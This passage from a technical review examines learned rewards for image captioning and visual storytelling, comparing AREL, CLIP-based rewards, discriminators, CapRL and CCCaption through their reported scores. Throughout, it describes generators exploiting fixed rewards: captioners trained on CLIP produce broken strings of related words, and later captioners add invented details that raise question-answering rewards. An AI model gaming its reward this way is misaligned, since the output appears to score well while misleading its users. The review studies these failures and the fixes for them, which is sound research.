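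The phrase "this is a picture of" puzzled them because, as far as they knew, the systems had not been trained on captions. They suggest that caption-like sentences may be safe choices. Beam search favours safe choices, and AREL used it for its final stories, but during training the reward network received stories sampled from the generator. Nobody has tested whether the phrase was rare in the samples and common after beam search, but if it was, the reward network would have had few chances to learn to penalise it.

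Wang and colleagues started AREL from a cross-entropy generator of the same design, but Modi and Parde did not count errors for that version. A simple experiment would settle most of the question by generating stories from both with the same beam search and counting the same errors. Separating Modi and Parde's explanation from the effect of a reward that does not depend on the other sentences would also require training AREL's generator with a reward for the whole story, and a sequential generator with AREL's reward.

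*Topic Adaptation and Prototype Encoding for Few-Shot Visual Storytelling* (2020) provides the closest substitute. It tests how well systems adapt to a new topic from five examples, including AREL and a cross-entropy system, both of which write each sentence separately with a shared decoder. The study measured the share of four-word sequences in each sentence that also occurred in an earlier sentence of the story. The rate was 3.9% for AREL, 4.6% for the cross-entropy system, 5.5% for the system trained on METEOR and 7.6% for the one trained on BLEU. For five-word sequences, AREL and the cross-entropy system were almost equal, at 2.4% and 2.5%.

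On this measure, AREL's training reduced repetition slightly, if at all. But GLAC Net scored 4.0%, about the same as AREL, although the two differed widely in Modi and Parde's count. Counting repeated short sequences is therefore evidently a poor way to measure how often whole sentences repeat. The study also deleted repeated sentences from its own system's stories, and it does not make clear whether it did the same for the other systems.

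Hu and colleagues measured how little each sentence overlapped with the earlier ones, so a higher score means less repetition. AREL scored 35.0. Their own cross-entropy generator scored 30.8 even though it carries memory from one sentence to the next, so a sequential design doesn't guarantee less repetition. Even so, one AREL story they print says in four slightly different ways that there were a lot of people, and repeats one version exactly.

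Human judgments also suggest that adversarial training did not add many of these errors. Wang and colleagues showed their judges two examples of bad stories, both of which include "this is a picture of". The judges still clearly preferred AREL to the cross-entropy generator on the criterion that covered repetition, though they could have had other reasons.

The evidence suggests that AREL's reward failed to remove faults the generator already had. A direct penalty can do more. In *Ordered Attention for Coherent Visual Storytelling* (2021), penalizing repetition within a story cut the rate of repeated word sequences from 0.14 to 0.04, and a learned prior over the story's words brought it down to 0.008.

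### Wrong colours and counts

Dai and colleagues examined their generator's failures and found many incorrect details, such as a yellow hat described as red or the wrong number of people. They suggest two causes. The first is that the training captions contain few examples of any particular detail, which would affect any generator. The second, which involves the reward, is that the emphasis on diversity may lead the generator to mention more details, some of them wrong.

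The reward could plausibly encourage wrong counts. Suppose a photo shows four people and the generator has overused "a group of people", so that phrase now gets a low reward. An evaluator that cannot count gives "three people" and "four people" the same higher reward, so the generator benefits from naming a number, even the wrong one. Training the evaluator on mismatched captions would rarely prevent this, because most of them describe entirely different scenes. A caption about a bus can teach the evaluator to look for a bus, but not to tell three people from four.

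Dai and colleagues give no error rates and no comparison with cross-entropy training, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their printed paragraphs show that the cross-entropy generator made such mistakes too. For one baseball photo, a person described a black helmet and a black and white uniform. The cross-entropy generator called the helmet blue. The adversarial generator described a white and blue uniform with one random vector and a black and white uniform with another.

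Shetty and colleagues' SPICE scores don't settle the question either. Adversarial training lowered the colour score from 10.1 to 7.9 with beam search but raised it from 5.9 to 7.8 with sampling, and these scores don't show what share of the colours was wrong. Measuring that would require a metric like the one for object hallucination, applied to colours and counts.

### More men and more parties

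Wang and colleagues found that their model's stories exaggerated imbalances in VIST. Mentions of men outnumbered mentions of women by 2.06 to 1 in the training stories, 2.16 to 1 in the human-written test stories and 3.44 to 1 in the generated stories. They also compared parties, weddings and graduations, the three most frequent events. The table converts their ratios into shares.

| Stories | Men, among mentions of men and women | Parties | Weddings | Graduations |
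|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, training set | 67% | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Human, test set | 68% | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Generated | 77% | 77% | 16% | 7% |

The test set gives the fairer comparison because the people and the generator wrote about the same photos. Parties made up 57% of the three events in the people's text and 77% in the generator's, a larger distortion than for gender.

Wang and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to "the models" and give no separate figures for cross-entropy training, so their figures don't show whether AREL increased it, reduced it or had no effect. A generator trained without a reward can also exaggerate. If a photo doesn't make a person's gender clear and the training stories say "he" two times in three, a search for the most probable sentence will choose "he" nearly every time. If that happened in about 29% of mentions and the rest matched the human stories,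 the male share would rise from 68% to 77%.

A learned reward should in principle discourage sentences about men, because they had become more common in the output than in human stories. Either the reward network did not detect the difference, or the difference arose mainly in the beam search, whose output was never given to the network.

### The plot of learned rewards

Wang and colleagues plotted the rewards that AREL's trained network gave to human stories and to AREL's own. The human stories scored higher on average. They conclude that the learned reward is smoother than the automatic scores and "more in line with human perception".

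The plot supports the first part of that, because the learned rewards are spread out, while BLEU-3 and CIDEr scores cluster near zero. The remaining gap between the averages also shows that the network had learned to separate human from generated stories to some degree.

But the network was trained to separate these two groups, and it could do so by recognising rare words or sentence lengths, without measuring whether a story is good. To show agreement with human perception, the rewards would have to rank machine stories roughly as people do. Wang and colleagues had five judges' verdicts on each of 150 AREL stories and could have compared them with the rewards, but report no such comparison. They also don't report what reward the network gave to the nonsense from METEOR training, or to a story that repeats one good sentence five times.

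## Later experiments with fixed, composite and updated rewards

From 2022, captioning researchers often took the reward from a large pretrained network instead of a discriminator. Generators rewarded using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, wrote captions that identified their photos far better, but the sentences degraded into loosely related words. Adding a grammar score or a discriminator, or training CLIP further on the broken captions, corrected much of this problem. None of these captioning studies compared a frozen discriminator with an updated one, so the value of updating it remains uncertain. Newer rewards are based on whether a caption answers questions about its photo, and they can encourage invented details.

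### CLIP as the reward

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector. They learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web to give matching pairs similar vectors. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used the similarity as a reward for captions:

R(I, c) = 2.5 · max(cos(v_I, v_c), 0),

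where v_I is the vector of the photo and v_c that of the caption. The evaluator of Dai and colleagues also compared an image vector with a text vector, but CLIP never trains on the generator's captions. Since a frozen version of that evaluator had scored poor captions above human ones, one would expect a frozen CLIP to have blind spots too.

Cho and colleagues first trained a captioner on MSCOCO with cross-entropy, then continued with self-critical training using one of several rewards. The last column of the table shows how often CLIP ranked the right photo first when given the caption as a search query.

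| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | CLIP score | Right photo first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 32.5 | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 38.2 | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIP reward | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIP | 37.7 | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIP and grammar | 16.9 | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

When CLIP was the only reward, it matched the generated captions to the right photos about twice as often as before, and more often than it matched human captions (29.5%). But CIDEr fell by almost 100 points. Unusual wording can't explain a fall that large, because human captions score around 85 on CIDEr.

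The damage is also visible in the printed examples. For a photo of planes seen through an airport window, the caption ends "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The CIDEr-trained generator wrote a dull but grammatical caption, "a window of an airport with planes on the runway".

This weakness comes from how CLIP is trained. Matching a web image with its text mostly requires recognising which things the text mentions, and word order rarely matters. A generator can therefore raise its score by adding another related word, even where it does not fit the sentence. Training a generator on the CLIP score produced strings of content words, whereas the METEOR-trained storyteller of Wang and colleagues had produced strings of function words.

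Adding CIDEr to the reward prevented the damage but also removed most of the benefit. The scores were close to those from CIDEr training alone, so CIDEr probably dominated the sum.

### A separate score for grammar

Cho and colleagues then taught CLIP's text network to recognise broken sentences. They made bad examples from human captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. A small additional network learned to estimate the probability g(c) that a caption is grammatical, while the text network continued to learn to match captions with photos. The new reward was

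R(I, c) = 2 · CLIP(I, c) + g(c).

The broken captions scored 0.067 higher on CLIP, on average, than the captions produced with this combined reward. If the retrained text network gives similar scores, that difference adds 0.13 to the reward, less than the generator would lose if g fell from 1 to 0.8. With the combined reward, CIDEr recovered from 11.2 to 71.0, and the captions still identified their photos more often than human captions did. For the airport photo, the generator wrote "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". Neither the CIDEr-trained generator nor the one trained on CLIP alone mentioned that the ground was wet, and only one of the five human captions did.

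Ten people compared captions of 50 photos from outside MSCOCO. Overall, they preferred captions from the CLIP and grammar reward to those from CIDEr training by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to those from cross-entropy training by 49.0% to 41.8%. The 7.2-point lead over cross-entropy training could be due to chance, since its standard error with 500 judgments is about 4.2 points even if all the judgments were independent. The CLIP and grammar reward and cross-entropy training were practically tied on relations between objects, at 44.6% and 44.2%. The judges saw no captions from the CLIP reward without the grammar score.

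The retrieval results in the table are partly circular, because CLIP supplied both the reward and the test. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* tested the public versions of the same captioners with an older retrieval network that is separate from CLIP. That network ranked the right photo first for 26.2% of the captions from cross-entropy training, 27.1% of those from CIDEr training and 44.2% of those from training with CLIP and grammar rewards. The gain therefore did not depend on using CLIP as the test. Some of it came from length, since the captions from the CLIP and grammar rewards averaged 13.0 words and the others about 9.5.

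The longer captions still used fewer distinct words than the cross-entropy captions (952 against 1,174). The paper attributes this kind of vocabulary loss to policy gradients. Only words that the generator samples can receive a reward, and after imitation training it mostly samples common ones. Policy-gradient training then makes those words even more likely, so rare words disappear even if the reward doesn't penalize them.

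To address this, the paper briefly trains the generator on human captions again. This training adjusts only the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into word probabilities, and gives extra weight to words to which the generator had assigned low probabilities. The best version multiplies the word probabilities of the original and adjusted generators when it writes a caption. CIDEr rose from 74.1 to 82.5 and SPICE from 19.8 to 20.6, and the right photo ranked first slightly more often, 45.5% of the time.

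The paper concludes that this restored the quality that training on CLIP had damaged. SPICE did come close to the cross-entropy captioner's 20.9, but CIDEr recovered only about a fifth of its loss, so the captions may have regained most of their accuracy while keeping an unusual style. Most of the CIDEr gain came from combining the two generators, as the adjusted generator alone reached a CIDEr of only 76.4.

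### Training CLIP on captions that had exploited it

Random errors may not resemble the mistakes a generator learns to make. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) therefore first let captioners exploit CLIP, then used the resulting captions as bad examples.

The researchers trained one captioner on the CLIP score and another on PAC-S, a version of CLIP retrained on cleaner captions. Both captioners wrote broken captions for the training photos. The researchers then continued CLIP's own training, with two of these captions per photo as extra wrong answers. For a batch of N photos, CLIP had to pick out each photo's human caption from 3N texts. They then froze the retrained CLIP and used it as the reward for a new captioner. This amounts to one round of the alternation that adversarial training repeats many times.

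The table shows results on MSCOCO. "Repeated words" is the average number per caption. Ordinary captions also have some because they use "a" more than once.

| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words | Right photo first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 112.4 | 1.47 | 24.8% |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.36 | 25.7% |
| CLIP | 1.1 | 11.17 | – |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.08 | – |
| Retrained CLIP | 81.4 | 2.63 | 47.1% |

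The PAC-S captioner often added vague settings to the end of a sentence, such as "in the living room area area" in a caption about a man with a game controller. After training with the retrained CLIP, the caption ended with the controller. Repetition fell by about three quarters compared with the original CLIP reward but was still higher than after cross-entropy training. The captioner could therefore still exploit the new reward to some extent, and the researchers did not try a further round.

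They also compared different kinds of bad examples. With errors made by hand, such as repeated or missing words, the new captioner scored 41.2 on CIDEr. Using captions from the CLIP-trained captioner instead raised the score to 57.3. Captions from the PAC-S captioner raised it to 78.9, and both sets together raised it to 81.4. Adding the hand-made errors to that mixture lowered the score to 60.4.

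This suggests that examples of real exploits work better than invented ones, but the earlier grammar score from Cho and colleagues also used hand-made errors and reached a CIDEr of 71.0. Moratelli and colleagues reached 72.0 with the same kind of image network, but with slightly more repetition. Hand-made errors may be enough if a separate grammar score judges them, and less useful if they only serve as wrong answers in the matching task.

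### Combining CLIP with a discriminator

A discriminator can also stay separate from CLIP and keep learning as the generator changes. Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau (2024), in *Distinctive Image Captioning*, used the reward

r = 0.94 · S + 0.06 · D,

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the caption, and S measures how distinctive the caption is. The discriminator is a small network that receives CLIP's vector for the caption. It trains at every step on human captions and the generator's latest ones. CLIP itself stays frozen.

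To compute S, the method compares the match between caption and photo with the closest competitors in the batch:

S ≈ (match − best match of another caption with this photo) + (match − best match of this caption with another photo).

Suppose "one person is standing" matches its photo with a cosine of 0.25, another caption matches the photo at 0.30, and the sentence matches some other photo at 0.27. Then S is −0.05 − 0.02 = −0.07. A more specific caption might match its photo at 0.32 and the nearest other photo at 0.26, which gives 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. This difference in S changes the total reward by 0.14. The discriminator can contribute up to 0.06, so it matters despite its small weight.

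Chaffin and colleagues point out that using CLIP alone can also make the generator lose the ability to write correct sentences. This can happen when well-written but generic captions repeatedly get negative rewards, which make all their words less likely without indicating what to write instead. A discriminator gives such captions some credit for being well written.

The researchers show captions from a generator that exploited the reward when nothing controlled its writing, but they report no scores for it. They report scores for a generator trained with Cho and colleagues' fixed grammar network instead of the discriminator. A high self-BLEU in the table means that the generated captions resemble one another.

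| Training | Right photo first | CIDEr | SPICE | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.1% | 109.0 | 20.7 | 70.5 |
| CLIP and fixed grammar network | 31.8% | 41.2 | 19.7 | 80.7 |
| CLIP and updated discriminator | 34.7% | 46.2 | 18.5 | 68.9 |
| As above, with the closest competing caption as baseline | 31.5% | 78.5 | 19.8 | 62.3 |
| As above, with competing photos too | 35.2% | 76.1 | 19.2 | 58.0 |
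| As above, also learning from human captions | 33.8% | 86.2 | 20.1 | 57.6 |

The second and third rows compare results without and with the discriminator. With it, the captions could be matched to their photos more often and were much less alike. CIDEr rose by five points but SPICE fell by 1.2, so it is unclear whether the captions were more accurate.

Self-BLEU may have dropped because the discriminator lowered the reward for overused phrases. CLIP gives high scores to captions with phrases such as "in the background", and the generator learned to use them everywhere. A grammar network is unlikely to penalize these phrases because they are correct English, but a discriminator can learn that the generator uses them far more often than people do.

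However, the discriminator also differed from the grammar network in its training data. It learned from the generator's real output from the start, while the grammar network learned only from randomly damaged captions. Chaffin and colleagues did not test a discriminator frozen after its initial training, which would have separated the effect of updating from that of the training data. The largest gain in CIDEr, from 46.2 to 78.5, came from changing the baseline, not from the discriminator. The researchers note that a stronger baseline lowers the CLIP part of the reward, which gives the discriminator more influence.

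In *CgT-GAN*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed the discriminator in one of their tests. Their system learns from unpaired photos and sentences, so no photo comes with a caption describing it. The generator is the language model GPT-2, which receives CLIP's vector for the photo. It first learns to reconstruct sentences from their CLIP vectors and then trains on the sum of two rewards.

The discriminator supplies one reward by judging whether a caption resembles the collected sentences. Unlike the captioning discriminators of 2017 and 2018, it receives only the text. CLIP supplies the other reward, which depends on the photo. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions, so comparing them directly gives a weak signal. The system instead represents each photo by an average of the vectors of all the collected sentences, with much larger weights for sentences that match the photo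 well. It rewards captions whose vectors are close to this average. Using the average instead of comparing captions directly with photos raised CIDEr from 88.9 to 108.1.

The table shows what each reward contributed. The sentences came either from MSCOCO, shuffled so that the pairing was lost, or from web captions.

| Reward | CIDEr, MSCOCO text | SPICE, MSCOCO text | CIDEr, web text | SPICE, web text |
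|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator only | 75.6 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| CLIP only | 46.4 | 16.5 | 28.2 | 12.8 |
| Both | 108.1 | 20.5 | 49.8 | 12.5 |

Removing the discriminator more than halved CIDEr with MSCOCO text and cut it by 43% with web text. With web text, SPICE hardly changed, which suggests that the captions still mentioned the right things and that mainly their wording got worse. By contrast, removing CLIP with web text cut SPICE from 12.5 to 4.8, as expected, since the discriminator cannot compare a sentence with the photo.

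Part of the discriminator's benefit with MSCOCO text came from training the generator to imitate the style of MSCOCO captions, which raises CIDEr scores on this test set. Yu and colleagues report no human ratings to show how much the captions improved for readers.

Updated rewards have also returned in image generation. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-GRPO, which alternates between training an image generator and training its reward model. It builds on GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares the reward for each of several outputs from the same input with their average. Because generators had learned to exploit fixed models of human preference, the reward model is trained to score a set of reference images above the generator's latest images. The paper reports win rates of 70.0% for image quality and 72.4% for aesthetics in human comparisons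 with the original generator and one trained by an earlier GRPO method. These rates do not isolate the effect of updating the reward, because the reference images also gave the generator new examples of good pictures to learn from.

### Several rewards for one story

Researchers in visual storytelling more often combined fixed rewards. Hu and colleagues' ReCo-RL, which human judges preferred to AREL, uses three. The relevance reward favours sentences that name things mentioned in the human stories for the same photos. The coherence reward uses the pretrained language model BERT to estimate how likely each sentence is to follow the one before it. The expressiveness reward favours sentences that repeat fewer word sequences from earlier in the story.

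Each reward would be easy to exploit alone. A list of objects could earn a high relevance reward, and a sentence about something unrelated would avoid all repetition. Combining the rewards makes these shortcuts less effective, because a list reads badly after an ordinary sentence and an unrelated sentence names the wrong things. AREL's reward covers one sentence at a time and does not protect against these shortcuts in this way.

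However, the expressiveness reward measures only repetition, not whether the language is vivid. The relevance reward also depends on human stories, so it can fail to credit a correct detail that no storyteller mentioned. *TARN-VIST* (2024) has a similar limitation. It extracts topics in advance from the photos and story text, and uses two rewards to keep the generated story's topic close to that of the human story. This is less strict than matching n-grams, but a good story on a different theme would still earn less reward.

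### Captions that answer questions

Large models that accept both images and text can now write and judge image descriptions several paragraphs long. *CapRL++* used one such judge, UnifiedReward, as the reward for training a captioner with GRPO, and found that the captioner got worse at describing images. The paper attributes this to biases in the judge's training data that are hard to control.

*CapRL* (2025), the earlier version of the method, replaces the general verdict with a question-answering test. A language model reads the caption and answers questions about the image. It has no access to the image, so it cannot look there for details the caption omits. The reward is higher when more of the answers are correct, and elegant phrasing raises it only if it helps the model answer.

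The resulting three-billion-parameter captioner performed about as well as a 72-billion-parameter model, and better than its baseline by an average of 8.4%, in a test where a language model answers questions from captions. This test closely resembles the training reward, so the result is better evidence that the captions contain useful information than that they are good in other respects. Models pretrained on the captioner's descriptions of five million images also improved across 12 benchmarks, which is more independent evidence of the captions' quality.

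A reward based on questions misses false statements that no question covers. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted a training run in which the reward kept rising while the captions became markedly less correct in the later stages. They suggest that the captioner had learned to add more and more detail, because some of it answered questions and nothing penalised the rest if it was invented.

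They therefore distinguish two properties. Completeness is the share of the facts in the image that the caption mentions, and correctness is the share of the caption's statements that are true. If an image contains 20 facts, a caption that states 10 of them and nothing else has a completeness of 0.50 and a correctness of 1. A longer caption with 12 true statements and 4 false ones has a completeness of 0.60 and a correctness of 0.75, so a reward for completeness alone favours it.

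Nobody can list every fact in an image, so the method estimates both properties. For completeness, a frozen model answers questions from the caption, as in CapRL, but the questions come from four different models to cover more of the image. For correctness, the system splits the caption into up to five short statements, and another frozen model compares each with the image. The total reward is

R = 0.05 · completeness + 0.95 · correctness.

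In the example, the shorter caption receives 0.975 and the longer one 0.743. Tang and colleagues say the weights are uneven because hallucinations are rare. If most captions are almost entirely correct, their correctness scores differ little, and those differences need a large weight to matter.

The table shows tests on images of charts (ChartQA) and images with text (OCRBench). The captioner is a model with two billion parameters.

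| Reward | Completeness, charts | Correctness, charts | Completeness, text | Correctness, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding only correctness cut completeness on images with text by almost ten points. A caption can avoid mistakes by leaving out difficult details, such as small print. The combined reward avoided this drop and raised all four scores above those of the untrained captioner.

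The evidence that a completeness reward causes hallucination is weaker. Rewarding completeness alone lowered correctness by only 0.4 points on images with text and raised it by 1.3 points on charts. Across nine datasets, CapRL's captioner scored 66.9 on correctness, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from. Tang and colleagues call this 0.9-point drop a significant increase in hallucination, but they give no measure of uncertainty. CCCaption's gain in correctness over its starting model was even smaller, from 70.2 to 70.6.

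If all five captions sampled for an image answer a question correctly, GRPO has no difference between them to learn from. CCCaption therefore uses such questions less often as training continues, which raised the average of the four scores in the table from 69.2 to 70.1.

In a separate comparison, the model Qwen3-VL-32B chose between each system's captions and those of three other models. CCCaption scored 46.4 and CapRL 17.6, where zero means equal to the other models. Most of that difference comes from the models they started with, which scored 41.4 and −6.9. CapRL improved on its starting model by 24.5 points and CCCaption by 5.0, though a stronger model is harder to improve. Model judges often favour longer and more detailed text, so human ratings would better test whether the extra detail helps.
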